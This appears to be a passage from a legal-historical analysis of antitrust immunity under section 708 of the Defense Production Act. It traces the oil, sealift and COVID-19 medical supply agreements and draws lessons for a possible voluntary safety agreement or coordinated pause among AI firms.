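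The lenders' agreement is much weaker evidence about the act's present text. The 1950 act expressly connected section 708 with fighting inflation, and its declaration of policy said that "normal civilian production and purchases must be curtailed and redirected". Firms that wanted to restrain supply today could not rely on those provisions. They would have to show that restraint helps "provide for the national defense", the section's stated purpose since 2009.

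The statute also no longer expressly protects an "omission to act," as it did for the lenders in 1951. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that these words survived the 1975 rewrite, but in 1991 Congress replaced them with "action taken" to develop or carry out an agreement. A plaintiff could argue that refusing a loan or withholding a product is not an action. The defendant could reply that following an approved plan is an action even when the plan requires restraint. The defendant probably has the better argument, because subsection (h)(9) withdraws protection from any "act or omission" after an agreement ends, and there would be no reason to mention omissions if the defense never covered them.

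The necessity finding might have been the hardest part for the lenders. Under the present section, the Attorney General would have had to find that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved without an agreement. By March 9, 1951, the Federal Reserve had just raised reserve requirements and won the freedom to stop supporting bond prices. An opponent could have asked why the Attorney General did not wait a few months to see whether those changes worked.

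## Oil supply from 1951 to 1975

The voluntary agreement on foreign oil outlasted the lending program and most of the arms committees. It began in 1951, after Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (later BP). When the Suez Canal closed in 1956, it protected American oil companies' efforts to supply Europe, even though the Justice Department was then suing five large American oil companies over an alleged world cartel. American companies still wanted to use the agreement in 1967. After the 1973 embargo, a new agreement let companies share supply data with an international agency, and Congress used the occasion to rewrite section 708.

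### Replacing Iran's oil

Western Europe got about 70% of its oil from east of Suez, and about a third of that came from Anglo-Iranian, according to TIME's *Iran*. A dispute between Iran and one British company therefore threatened nearly a quarter of Western Europe's supply. Other companies could produce more elsewhere, but someone had to decide which companies would pump, refine and ship the extra oil. Rivals who make such decisions together in private risk prosecution for dividing the market.

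The 1951 agreement let American companies work on these questions through a Foreign Petroleum Supply Committee. A federal official administered the agreement, and the companies had immunity only for joint actions that official approved. Luke Finlay, who handled government relations for Standard Oil of New Jersey (Jersey Standard, later Exxon), told the Interior Department in 1967 that American companies had "no legal sanction for effective collaboration" in an oil emergency except through this committee (*Letter From the Manager of the Government Relations Department, Standard Oil Company*).

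### The cartel case

Before the Iranian crisis, officials had already worried about cooperation among the big oil companies. In 1946 Jersey Standard and Socony-Vacuum (later Mobil) were negotiating to buy into Aramco, which held Saudi Arabia's oil concession. Socony-Vacuum's general counsel warned colleagues that the deal would give seven companies practical control of the Eastern Hemisphere's crude oil reserves, according to *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, a chapter of a Senate subcommittee report. Attorney General Tom Clark raised no objection. The companies signed the contracts in March 1947, but the Antitrust Division began analyzing them only in 1948. Its records include a recommendation to take no action because antitrust policy had to be consistent with foreign policy and national security.

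In 1952, a year after giving American companies immunity to cooperate abroad in an emergency, the government began investigating the oil industry for cooperating abroad. The FTC had prepared a report on the international oil cartel, and President Truman ordered a grand jury investigation once it was clear that the report would become public. The FTC recounts that 21 oil companies received subpoenas that August. The grand jury convened on September 3 (Kirkland, 1952, *In re Investigation of World Arrangements with Relation to Production*).

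The Departments of State, Defense and the Interior warned the National Security Council that a criminal trial could seriously harm American foreign policy. They did not ask for a complete exemption, and the State Department's *Security and International Issues Arising From the Current Situation in Petroleum* accepted that no responsible official could call American law "wholly inapplicable" to the companies' foreign operations. A paper giving the Justice Department's side, which the State Department later published, answered that the cartel was itself "a serious threat to our national security". It alleged that at least three companies had overcharged the Mutual Security Agency, which ran American foreign aid, by about $70 million in roughly three years.

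Truman sided mostly with the diplomats. On January 12, 1953, days before leaving office, Truman (1953) told the Attorney General that a civil case might serve national security better than a criminal one. He offered to end the grand jury proceedings if the companies would produce the same records for a civil suit. The companies refused, according to *World Oil* (1953), an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. Anglo-Iranian had already persuaded a judge to quash its subpoena after the British government objected.

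The Eisenhower administration replaced the criminal case with a civil suit against Jersey Standard, Socony-Vacuum, Standard Oil of California, the Texas Company and Gulf. According to minutes published by the State Department, the Secretary of State feared that even a civil suit would "seriously prejudice" foreign relations unless the government conducted it carefully. The suit accused the five companies of conspiring with Royal Dutch and British Petroleum to fix prices and control world production, according to TIME's *Oil*. About seven years later, Jersey Standard and Gulf signed consent decrees, admitting no guilt but promising to stay out of cartel deals for 25 years. The case ended in 1968 without a trial.

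The historian Burton Kaufman, in *Oil cartel case*, argues that concern for national security destroyed most of the suit's value as a check on the oil companies. TIME offered another explanation, reporting that even the government's antitrust lawyers knew the case was "none too strong." Both may be right. As Kaufman describes it, the government gave up its criminal attack on the companies' joint production ventures and pursued their marketing and pricing agreements instead. The joint ventures gave a few companies control of Middle Eastern oil, so the remaining case could do little to reduce that control even if the government won.

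### The Suez committee

The cartel suit was still pending when Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in July 1956. A plan of action dated August 10, made under the 1951 agreement, set up a Middle East Emergency Committee to prepare for a shortage. The 1955 limit to military equipment did not apply because the plan was part of an existing agreement. The Press reported in *U.S. To Help Europe Make Up Oil Loss* (1956) that fifteen American companies would pool their resources.

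Fighting closed the Suez Canal in the autumn of 1956, and Europe lost pipeline deliveries from Iraq. In late November the French government had only enough oil for about two months, according to TIME's *Oil* (1956). The closure also trapped tankers there, and the research organization EPRINC (1956) listed their names and tonnage.

The shortage was largely one of ships. Tankers from the Persian Gulf now had to sail around Africa to reach Europe, so they could make fewer trips a year. Oil from the Americas had a shorter journey, so using it left more tankers free for other routes. A planning paper for a crisis after Suez, published by the State Department, forecast that the Western Hemisphere could send Europe an extra million barrels a day in an emergency.

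Pooling would help the companies make these substitutions. Suppose one company had oil in Texas and a customer in India, while another had oil in Kuwait and a customer in France. If each supplied the other's customer, both voyages would be much shorter. To find such swaps, the companies would have to tell one another where their ships were, how much oil they had and whom they supplied, which is much the same information a cartel would need.

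The government held the plan back for several weeks. Arthur Flemming, director of the Office of Defense Mobilization, met the presidents of the major oil companies in November, and they agreed that it was too early to begin. The presidents wanted to pool their ships later, which they thought would be much more efficient than acting separately, according to minutes published by the State Department. The government seems to have waited for diplomatic reasons. Britain and France had joined Israel in attacking Egypt, and The Press reported that Washington would probably act once a United Nations force had stabilized the situation.

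Attorney General Herbert Brownell, whose department was also running the cartel suit, reluctantly approved the pooling. He said the plan had features that "I might well deem objectionable in other circumstances", but that the free world did not have enough tankers to meet Europe's needs without it. The law did not yet require a necessity finding, but Brownell came close to making one by identifying a physical limit that the companies could not overcome on their own. An Attorney General who approved a coordinated pause would similarly need to explain why each AI firm could not slow down by itself.

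On November 30 the White House cleared the way for the companies to coordinate. Its announcement, reproduced with Eisenhower's *Memorandum for Arthur S. Flemming, Director of Defense Mobilization*, gave the aims as "the most efficient use of tankers" and the greatest possible supply of petroleum products. Brownell approved an amended plan on December 3.

The Organization for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), which represented seventeen Western European countries that used the oil, decided which European countries would go short, rather than the companies. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Consulate General at Dhahran* acknowledged that the arrangement would in effect pool deliveries to Western Europe. The American committee worked with three European industry groups in turn. Britain organized the first, and Britain, France and the Netherlands organized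 the second. The OEEC set up the third after the canal and pipelines closed. Finlay writes that the official in charge of the 1951 agreement approved the committee's activities in each case, which brought those activities under the agreement's antitrust protection.

The program had trouble getting enough oil to ship. The Harvard Crimson's *Eisenhower Asks Oil Shipments to Europe* reported that by February 1957 officials were explaining why it was lagging. Much of the blame fell on state regulators, according to TIME's *How to Get Bad Publicity*. The Texas Railroad Commission controlled 45% of American oil production and had so far refused to raise its limits by much. Crude oil prices rose 12% to a record average of $3.25 a barrel. The voluntary agreement protected companies that shared tankers, but it let nobody make Texas produce more oil.

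In 1957, Senate critics examined the emergency program and the cartel suit together in joint hearings held by the Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee and a subcommittee on public lands. An appendix to the U.S. Senate's *Emergency Oil Lift Program and Related Oil Problems* (1957) includes documents on the Suez committee, oil prices and the civil suit. Grouping these documents shows what the senators suspected, but it does not prove that the Suez committee raised prices. TIME blamed the price increase on the independent producers who dominated the Texas commission. The suit did not conflict with the immunity, which covered only what officials had requested under the agreement.

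War in the Middle East threatened supplies again in 1967, and Finlay urged the Interior Department to insist on using the Foreign Petroleum Supply Committee. The State and Interior Departments turned down a separate proposal for a committee of American and British companies. They feared that other governments would hear of it and suspect the two countries of concealing how much oil their companies could supply.

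### Sharing data with the International Energy Agency

In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and embargoed the United States and several other countries. Oil-importing governments responded with the Agreement on an International Energy Program, which the United States signed on November 18, 1974. Members of the new International Energy Agency promised to hold emergency stocks, prepare to reduce consumption and share oil if supplies fell by 7% or more.

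Governments could not run this system alone, because private companies owned most of the cargoes and knew their destinations. The program therefore included an information system and relied on companies to help redirect oil. Competitors from several countries would report to the same agency and plan deliveries together.

The United States used section 708 to let its companies take part through a voluntary agreement developed in 1975. Congress had repealed the military limit in 1969, so officials no longer had to rely on the 1951 agreement. The Justice Department and the FTC wrote the safeguards. The agencies hired nobody new for this work and borrowed staff from other tasks, according to the Senate Banking Committee's report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1975* (1975).

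### Why Congress rewrote section 708

The DPA was due to expire in 1975, and the Ford administration asked for little more than a routine extension. Senator William Proxmire and two colleagues introduced a bill in April that also rewrote section 708. The Senate Banking Committee complained that the existing section was open-ended and contained no procedures for monitoring agreements or judging whether they were necessary. It traced this concern back to Senator William Fulbright in 1954, and wanted the section to have safeguards matching those in newer energy laws.

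The first version of the bill covered only agreements for defense production. The committee added the international energy program because a separate energy bill had not yet passed. It was uneasy about the program, which was an executive agreement that Congress had never approved. Governments could amend the program without asking Congress, which might give American companies immunity for activities that Congress had not considered. The section was in use for oil, while most of the munitions agreements had been inactive for years.

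The committees based their argument on the lack of safeguards rather than on a proven abuse. The House committee worried that companies might use meetings on a proposed agreement to reach agreements beyond its scope. The Justice Department replied that nobody had shown a need for the changes, which in essence would "merely codify" the safeguards it already used. This reasonably described the Department's practice, but a later Attorney General could have abandoned those safeguards without asking Congress.

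The rewrite turned the blanket immunity into a defense that required good faith. It also made rulemaking, transcripts and monitoring compulsory, and added the threat and necessity findings. The FTC supported these safeguards. The Senate committee's version would have given the FTC a veto over a sponsor's rules, but the final law required only consultation.

The Defense Department objected that the threat finding would appear to prevent "orderly planning" before a direct threat existed. An opponent of an AI agreement could quote that objection today. But the Senate committee said it had relaxed the required findings so that the President could seek agreements in emergencies "short of war or mobilization." Its version used the current law's wording, "may pose a direct threat", so the committee's explanation deserves more weight than the objection of a department that disliked the bill.

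Congress also nearly left the oil companies exposed to antitrust suits by accident. The DPA expired on November 30, 1975, before the new bill became law, and the old immunity covered only acts committed while the DPA was in effect. The Federal Energy Administration warned that this gap cast doubt on the international energy agreement. Congress passed a second bill to close the gap, and both bills became law on December 16. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the extension reached back to November 30, while the new version of section 708 was to take effect 120 days after enactment.

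### Section 708A and section 252

The same law created section 708A, a parallel set of procedures for the international energy program. The Senate committee wanted more flexibility for that program because foreign governments and companies would be involved. But under the law, a separate energy bill would supersede section 708A if it passed, and President Ford signed that bill, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, on December 22. Section 708A therefore seems to have had little or no practical effect, and Congress repealed it in 1991.

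Section 252 of the energy act gave oil companies a separate antitrust defense for work on the international program. Under the meeting rules in the U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements*, consumers, other oil companies and congressional committees may normally attend, and the antitrust agencies must receive notice and an agenda. The public normally receives notice too, but not of meetings to carry out an agreement during an international supply emergency. This exception lets companies respond quickly without excluding the antitrust agencies.

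The special defense was narrower than section 708. Ford's budget office warned that the energy act would rule out new international oil agreements outside the program. A Justice Department survey of emergency energy powers still lists both section 708 and section 252, and the Energy Department has since used section 708 for nuclear fuel.

Section 252 also fell behind the policy it was meant to support. It originally protected companies only when they helped plan or carry out the agency's system for allocating oil. The United States later persuaded its partners to rely on coordinated releases from government stocks, but the defense did not cover companies that helped with those releases until Congress amended the section (Federal Register 1998). A special law for AI firms could have the same weakness. If it protected cooperation on only one kind of safety test, the firms might need another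 law when researchers developed a better test.

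## Standing agreements for wartime shipping

American oil companies made their 1951 agreement after Iran's oil nationalization had cut off supplies. In contrast, the Transportation Department's Maritime Administration runs two agreements that companies join before a crisis begins. In the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, operators of dry-cargo ships promise to carry military equipment and supplies when the armed forces need extra shipping. They also promise to provide "intermodal" equipment, such as the containers, trailers and cranes that move cargo between ships, trucks and trains. The Voluntary Tanker Agreement is a similar arrangement for ships that carry refined fuel.

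### Joining the sealift agreement

The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification* (2024) contains the current terms. An operator of US-flag ships joins by filing an application and signing a contract with U.S. Transportation Command, which arranges transport for the armed forces. The contract legally requires the operator to provide ships and sets the method for calculating payment. Enrollment is voluntary, but an enrolled ship must serve if the Pentagon activates the agreement, according to the Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA)*.

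Members get priority for defense cargo in peacetime, but the government does not pay them for enrolling. Transportation Command turns first to members' US-flag ships, then to other operators' US-flag ships, and only later to foreign-flag ships. An operator that wants peacetime defense contracts must commit at least half of its US-flag capacity to the agreement.

The Maritime Security Program also pays some members an annual stipend for each ship to cover part of the extra cost of sailing under the US flag. These members must belong to the sealift agreement and cannot leave it during the original term of their stipend contract, while other members can leave on thirty days' notice. The government could similarly keep AI firms in a safety agreement by making membership a condition of a separate contract that the firms want.

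In March 2026 the sealift agreement covered 101 of the 188 large US-flag merchant ships, and the tanker agreement covered 14, according to the Maritime Administration's *U.S.-flag fleet dashboard* (2026). In September 2025 the 102 ships then in the sealift agreement could carry about 4.3 million tons, or 47% of the fleet's total, and the 13 in the tanker agreement could carry about 0.5 million tons, based on the ship-by-ship list in the Maritime Administration's *United States-Flag Privately-Owned Merchant Fleet Report* (2025). Operators of the sealift ships included Maersk Line, Matson, APL, Hapag-Lloyd USA and Pasha Hawaii.

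### The three stages

When the Pentagon needs more ships, it first asks members and other carriers to volunteer them. If they offer too little, the head of Transportation Command can activate the agreement in stages, with the Secretary of Defense's approval. The shares below come from a Maritime Administration pamphlet (2022). The Pentagon sets the minimums for Stages I and II each year, so those two figures may have changed.

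| Stage | Share of a member's capacity | Condition for activation |
|---|---|---|
| I | 15% | Volunteers have not offered enough |
| II | 40% | Stage I and volunteers are not enough |
| III | 50%, or 100% for ships in the Maritime Security Program | Stages I and II are not enough and no other shipping is available |

According to the Maritime Administration's *Instructions for Enrollment in the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA) Program* (2025), an operator's Stage III commitment is either all of its capacity in the Maritime Security Program or half the capacity of its entire US-flag fleet, whichever is larger. An operator with ten identical ships would commit the capacity of five ships if three were in the program, and of seven if seven were.

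The application form in the same package, dated August 2025, still binds applicants to the 2014 agreement, although a new version replaced it in October 2024. A company that joined using this form should ask the agency which version applies, because the section 708 defense depends on following the approved terms.

A military operation that the Secretary of Defense designates as a contingency operation is enough to allow an activation, even if the President has not declared an emergency. The Maritime Administrator must notify the Attorney General and the FTC's chair, but neither can veto the decision. At Stage III the Secretary of Transportation allocates members' ships under the DPA's compulsory powers, so a company that volunteered in peacetime may have little choice by then.

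### What competitors may plan together

Matson and Pasha Hawaii compete to carry cargo between the US mainland and Hawaii, and both belong to the sealift agreement. If the Pentagon took three of Matson's ships, Matson might ask Pasha to carry containers for some of Matson's customers and to reschedule its own sailings so that Hawaii still got regular deliveries. Without antitrust protection, a plaintiff could accuse the two companies of dividing up customers and limiting capacity.

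Members can deal with this through a carrier coordination agreement, which may cover chartering ships or cargo space, sharing equipment and terminals, and coordinating ship movements. Members may use one when a stage is active or when the Pentagon has asked for volunteers.

General approval of the sealift agreement does not protect these arrangements. The Maritime Administrator must certify each one, and the Attorney General must make a separate necessity finding. Members can seek both in peacetime so the arrangement is ready when they need it. AI firms could similarly seek approval for a joint response to a failed safety test before any model fails one.

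Ship operators already cooperate more than most competitors do. In foreign trade, they file vessel-sharing agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission under the Shipping Act of 1984. An Attorney General could therefore reasonably worry less about a few more shared voyages than about new cooperation among AI firms that have always built their models separately.

Most of the peacetime activity is planning. The Maritime Administration and Transportation Command jointly chair a planning group that includes every member and representatives of maritime labor. The group compares the military's likely needs with the ships available and recommends how to move the cargo. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement* (2019) calls this role in military planning the "keystone" of the program.

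In June 2015 the group held a two-day exercise at Scott Air Force Base in Illinois. The Maritime Administration's notice, *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement/Joint Planning Advisory Group Table Top Exercise* (2015), appeared in the Federal Register four weeks later, on July 1. That seems to have been late under FEMA's rules for either an open or a closed meeting. A carrier should not lose its defense because of the government's mistake, but the mistake shows that officials can become careless about a long-running program.

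The carriers and the Pentagon may not use the planning group to negotiate or discuss contracts. Each carrier agrees on its rates separately with Transportation Command. The text does not expressly forbid carriers to discuss rates among themselves, but it does not authorize them to do so, so carriers that used a planning meeting to settle what they would charge would have no antitrust defense.

Members send their capacity data to the government, including each ship's speed, container capacity and usable deck space. The tanker agreement has clearer limits on what competitors learn about one another. The Maritime Administration's *Renewal of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement Program* (2022) lets officials ask members to share competitively sensitive information directly with one another only when necessary, and requires officials to supervise the exchange closely. A Transportation Command contracting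 officer sets charter rates at the prevailing market rate. Members that receive no federal tanker stipend contribute ships in proportion to the tonnage they control. A sponsor drafting an AI agreement could borrow the rule on sensitive information almost word for word.

The tanker text is less helpful on whether section 708 protects restraint. It offers a defense for any "act or omission to act", although Congress removed those words from the defense in 1991. The drafters probably copied an old clause, because the same passage requires a company to have "fully complied" with the DPA, another phrase that Congress changed in 1991. The Justice Department's approval of the text is therefore weak evidence that the department still regards omissions as covered. An agreement also cannot give companies a broader defense than the statute does.

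### Nearly thirty years of renewals

The Maritime Administration announced the program in *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement* (October 1995). Later renewals are based on the text it published on February 13, 1997. The agency extended the agreement every two years at first, and later for five years at a time. The present term ends on October 1, 2029.

The Maritime Administrator made the threat finding for the current text by repeating the statute's words. The published notice does not identify an enemy, a war or a shipping shortage. The 1997 text came before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the 2024 renewal came three years after US forces left Afghanistan. The threat finding has therefore not blocked early planning for sealift, although the Defense Department feared in 1975 that it would. Officials have since taken a similar approach to nuclear fuel and munitions.

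The renewals also suggest that the Justice Department accepts that an official below cabinet rank can sponsor an agreement and make the threat finding, although a court might disagree. The Secretary of Transportation delegated the sponsor's role to the Maritime Administrator, another Senate-confirmed official, even though Executive Order 13603 appears to rule out passing it on. The Justice Department has repeatedly approved agreements made this way.

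The 2024 renewal came close enough to the deadline to create a legal risk. The head of the Antitrust Division made the necessity finding on September 26, five days before the old term ended, but the Federal Register published it on October 2, one day after the term ended. Because the finding should have been published before the term expired, a plaintiff could argue that the agreement had lapsed and that officials should have restarted the approval process. A judge might well excuse a one-day delay, but the shipping companies would have to argue for that.

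The tanker agreement did lapse. The Maritime Administration published a text in 1983, according to its *Revisions to the Voluntary Tanker Agreement* (2007), and replaced it in September 2008. That version expired in 2013, and the next one did not take effect until November 7, 2022. The agency had proposed the new text in November 2019 and held a public hearing in August 2020, so approval took three years. Officials may not act quickly on an AI sponsor's agreement either when nothing forces them to.

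In February 2022, during the gap, the agency's pamphlet still described the tanker agreement as one of its two emergency programs and listed two tankers as members. Maritime law lets some tanker operators choose to remain bound by an expired agreement. That would keep their ships available to the Pentagon, but it might not preserve their antitrust defense for joint actions.

### Volunteers have been enough so far

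As of February 2022, the Pentagon had never activated any stage of the sealift agreement, even during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Maritime Administration wrote that month that carriers had "always volunteered enough capacity" without activation. The agency was promoting the program, but it had little reason to understate how often the military had activated it.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon activated a stage during the 2026 war with Iran. The war began with US and Israeli strikes in February, according to MarineLink's *US and Iran Sign MOU to Settle War* (2026), and a US naval blockade was still in place in October, according to The Maritime Executive's *The Blockade on Iran is Deepening* (2026). No activation appears to have been announced. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because the agreement requires officials to notify the antitrust agencies but not the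 public.

Companies may still have used the antitrust protection, since an approved agreement for carriers to coordinate can operate once the Pentagon asks for volunteers. But the record contains no case in which a court tested the defense, and it does not show how well competitors would cooperate if the military took half their ships.

A critic could also ask why the agreement is necessary if volunteers have always been enough. One answer is that carriers volunteer partly because membership gives them peacetime cargo and a role in planning. Another is that a larger war would need far more ships. In its 2022 pamphlet, the agency estimated that the military would need more than 85 fuel tankers in a long, major conflict, about six times the number in the tanker agreement in March 2026. The Attorney General can reasonably approve preparations for a larger war, even if smaller wars did not require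 them.

### Why the military purpose makes approval easy

The sealift agreement shows that companies can use section 708 to make plans years before anyone needs them. It is weaker evidence that the Attorney General would approve a plan for AI safety, because moving troops and their equipment fits any definition of national defense. Congress has also endorsed this kind of agreement separately, by directing the Secretary of Transportation to establish one for ships that receive the Maritime Security Program stipend.

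The necessity finding is easier to make too. No single operator has enough ships for a major war, and the obvious alternative to a voluntary agreement is for the government to requisition ships. The risk to competition is limited because most coordination would happen only during a military operation and each carrier negotiates its own rates.

The agreement could still leave civilian customers with fewer ships. To limit this, the Maritime Administration reviews whether diverting the promised capacity would damage essential shipping services, and members can sometimes use foreign ships as replacements. Any capacity that civilians lose goes to the armed forces, which pay for it. In a coordinated pause, AI firms would withhold models from everyone, possibly for years. The Attorney General would have to weigh that loss against a reduction in risk, which is much harder to measure than cargo space.

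## Medical supplies during COVID-19

The shipping agreements were in place long before a major war might require them, but FEMA had no similar agreement for medical supplies when COVID-19 arrived and had to create one during a shortage. In March 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave out most of the protective equipment in the national stockpile, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. State and local governments asked FEMA for millions of gloves and N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air), far more than domestic manufacturers could supply.

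Suppliers could make better use of scarce stock if they knew what their competitors had. For example, a hospital that fears a shortage may place the same order with three distributors in the hope that one will fill it, so their combined orders overstate demand. The distributors could find the duplicates by comparing orders, but they could also use that information to divide up customers among themselves.

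### From the President's order to an approved agreement

On March 27, 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13911, which delegated his section 708 powers over medical supplies to the Secretaries of HHS and Homeland Security. The White House wrote that this was to "enable greater cooperation among private businesses". Homeland Security passed its powers to FEMA's Administrator, Pete Gaynor, who became the voluntary agreement's sponsor.

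FEMA may not have needed the order, because Homeland Security already had the same general powers under Executive Order 13603 and had delegated them to FEMA in January 2017. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), the notice that contains the approved text, cites both orders as authority.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since March 27 |
|---|---|---|
| March 27 | The President signs Executive Order 13911 | 0 |
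| May 12 | FEMA announces a public meeting | 46 |
| May 19 | FEMA publishes a draft agreement | 53 |
| May 21 | FEMA holds the public meeting | 55 |
| June 5 | The comment period closes | 70 |
| July 31 | The Attorney General makes the necessity finding | 126 |
| August 17 | FEMA publishes the agreement and the Justice Department publishes the finding | 143 |
| October 13 | Participants hold the first meeting to carry out the agreement | 200 |
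| December 8 | FEMA publishes the first plan of action | 256 |

Approval of the voluntary agreement took 143 days, or almost five months. Participants still could not coordinate supplies until FEMA activated a plan of action almost four months later.

FEMA officials blamed the delay partly on the DPA's mandatory waiting periods, according to GAO's June 2025 report *Defense Production Act*. FEMA asked Congress in November 2024 for more flexibility in emergencies. In accompanying testimony, also titled *Defense Production Act*, Russell (2025) gave the Attorney General's approval as an example of a minimum waiting period, but section 708 sets no minimum time for that step.

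The fixed periods account for only 17 days of the 143-day delay. FEMA had to wait ten days before consulting industry and give seven days' notice of the public meeting. It could use its 1981 rules instead of writing new ones. The 2009 shortcut for damage to critical infrastructure would have removed some of those 17 days, but FEMA followed the ordinary procedure.

The longest gap before approval was the 56 days between the end of the comment period and the Attorney General's finding. FEMA had to consider 34 comments before finishing the text of the agreement, and the Antitrust Division had to review the agreement and consult the FTC. Another 17 days passed before the finding and the agreement appeared in the Federal Register.

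A shortage of experienced staff probably also slowed the work. FEMA's DPA office had only four full-time employees. During the pandemic, 26 more people joined from FEMA, HHS and the Defense Department, but many needed training in the act, according to FEMA's review of its own response, cited by GAO. Officials told GAO they could make a similar agreement faster next time. The sponsor of an AI agreement could copy FEMA's text, but without an emergency it might give the work less attention.

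The published finding, the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020), does not explain why an agreement was necessary. It repeats the statutory test and records that the Antitrust Division reviewed the agreement, attended the open meeting and consulted the FTC, but it does not identify the less harmful alternatives that the Attorney General considered. Most people could guess the reasons for an agreement on masks in 2020, but critics would find it much harder to infer the reasons for an AI agreement from a one-page finding.

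### The five-day alternative

Medical distributors could seek antitrust guidance from the Justice Department without waiting for FEMA. On March 24, 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about pandemic health projects within seven days of receiving the information they needed. On March 30, McKesson, Cardinal Health, Owens & Minor, Medline and Henry Schein asked the Justice Department for a business review, which normally takes months. The distributors wanted to work with the government and one another to find, transport and distribute protective equipment and medicines.

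On April 4, five days after the request, the department replied that it did not intend to challenge their plans. FEMA's agreement took effect 135 days after that letter. AmerisourceBergen, another large distributor, received its own letter on April 20.

The distributors had assured the department that they would not use their cooperation to raise prices or reduce output or quality. The department reserved the right to sue if the cooperation harmed competition. In practice, the letter gave the distributors strong protection against criminal charges, given the department's record with business reviews.

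The letter gave the distributors no defense against anyone else. A hospital that thought they had used their discussions to raise prices could have sued for treble damages, and a state attorney general could have sued too. The distributors could have shown the judge the letter, but it would not have bound the court. Under an approved plan of action, they could have raised the section 708 defense against both suits.

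A business review is quicker because the department has less to decide. It only has to say what it intends to do about conduct it thinks is probably lawful, whereas the Attorney General's approval under section 708 can help protect conduct that would otherwise be illegal. AI firms could reasonably ask for a business review of shared safety testing. They would have much more trouble getting one for a coordinated pause, because the department would have to say it did not intend to challenge an apparent restriction on output.

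### One agreement, six plans

Under FEMA's May draft, a single committee of companies and officials would have shared information about supplies and cooperated in making and distributing them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Gaynor told the public meeting that companies needed "the space" to discuss bottlenecks and poor distribution.

The approved agreement kept the committee but assigned most of the practical work to sub-committees, each operating under a plan of action. The committee could recommend plans, but FEMA's text barred it from "widespread or collective exchange of information". A later passage, however, lets members share information collectively if the FEMA chair explicitly directs it. A cautious company would still have waited for a plan of action that covered the exchange.

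A company first signed the general agreement, which gave it no specific tasks. If FEMA then invited it to join a plan, it signed a second document accepting that plan's terms. Each plan needed its own necessity finding. Permission to discuss gloves therefore did not extend to vaccines, but every new product required another round of approval.

FEMA published six plans:

| Plan of action | Date published | Days since March 27, 2020 |
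|---|---|---|
| Personal protective equipment | December 8, 2020 | 256 |
| Diagnostic test kits and testing components | May 28, 2021 | 427 |
| Drugs, drug ingredients and associated devices | May 28, 2021 | 427 |
| Medical devices | May 28, 2021 | 427 |
| Medical gases | May 28, 2021 | 427 |
| Transport of medical supplies | February 7, 2022 | 682 |

The four plans of May 2021 appeared in one notice (Federal Register, 2021). FEMA's *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy for the Coordination* (2022), the last plan, covered "multimodal" supply chains, which use more than one form of transport. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2021) had announced a necessity finding for a further plan on October 15, 2021. If that finding was for the transport plan, as the dates suggest, FEMA took almost four months to publish it.

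FEMA could activate the agreement for any pandemic under a federal emergency declaration, not only COVID-19. It could also activate it before a declaration if the Administrator determined that one was likely and that the disease posed a direct threat to the national defense. An AI agreement could use a similar trigger, such as an official finding that a dangerous capability was likely to appear soon.

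A participant could withdraw on fifteen days' written notice but had to meet any obligations it had already accepted. FEMA's 1981 rules include no notice period, so FEMA evidently thought a short one was compatible with them. A participant that gave notice of withdrawal because the government had changed the terms did not have to carry out the change. That provision might reassure AI firms worried that a new administration would rewrite their agreement.

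FEMA also changed the description of the antitrust defense. The May draft covered any "act or omission to act", an old phrase that also appears in the tanker agreement. The August text followed the statute and covered only an "action".

### What suppliers of masks and gloves could tell one another

FEMA's *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy for the Manufacture* (2020) set the terms for protective equipment. Its main goal was to meet urgent requests anywhere in the country without interference from stockpiling. One sub-committee was to define what the country needed, and four others were to deal with respirators, gloves, gowns, and eye and face coverings. FEMA could wait to form any of them until it saw a need.

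Companies and trade associations could join only if FEMA invited them, and each sub-committee had to be reasonably representative of its industry. AdvaMed, which represents makers of medical devices, asked at the May meeting to take part, and FEMA told MedTech Dive that it would invite any relevant organizations. FEMA's fact sheet *Voluntary Agreement With Private Industry To Respond To Pandemics* (2021) describes the private participants as manufacturers, distributors and industry representatives. FEMA committed to publishing a list of participants every year.

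Participants agreed to give FEMA the data it needed, including how much equipment they had distributed and planned to distribute. They also helped FEMA check demand forecasts and decide which types of users should receive equipment first.

The plan treated a wide range of business data as competitively sensitive:

- prices and other terms of sale
- costs
- lists of customers and suppliers
- sales records and forecasts
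- inventories and production capacity
- shipping and delivery information

The plan barred participants from sharing sensitive information, including prices, directly with one another unless FEMA specifically asked them to after consulting the Justice Department and the FTC. FEMA could ask only in "exigent circumstances", meaning a shortage that the market probably could not fix in time to prevent serious harm, and only if passing the information through the agency was impractical or risky. Only companies whose help was necessary could take part.

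FEMA normally collected the data itself and had to combine the figures and remove names as far as possible before giving anything back. The Justice Department and the FTC had to approve each release. Reports for governors and other officials would generally give figures by county, while public reports could be no more detailed than state totals. A company that left the plan was expected to delete the sensitive data it had received, except for records it had to keep.

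Suppose two distributors had received orders for gloves from the same hospitals in one county. Each would have sent its orders and stock levels to FEMA, which could have told both that the orders in that county were well above what the hospitals needed. If the shortage became exigent, a FEMA official could have decided which distributor would supply which hospital. The distributors could have advised the official and carried out the decision, but could not have made it between themselves.

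Aggregating firms' data would protect it less well in AI than in medical supplies. With dozens of glove suppliers, a combined figure reveals little about any one of them. If only four AI firms submit the results of a safety test, each can subtract its own result from the total and roughly estimate the others. The sponsor of an AI agreement might have to keep the results within the government, or accept that the firms would learn something about one another's models.

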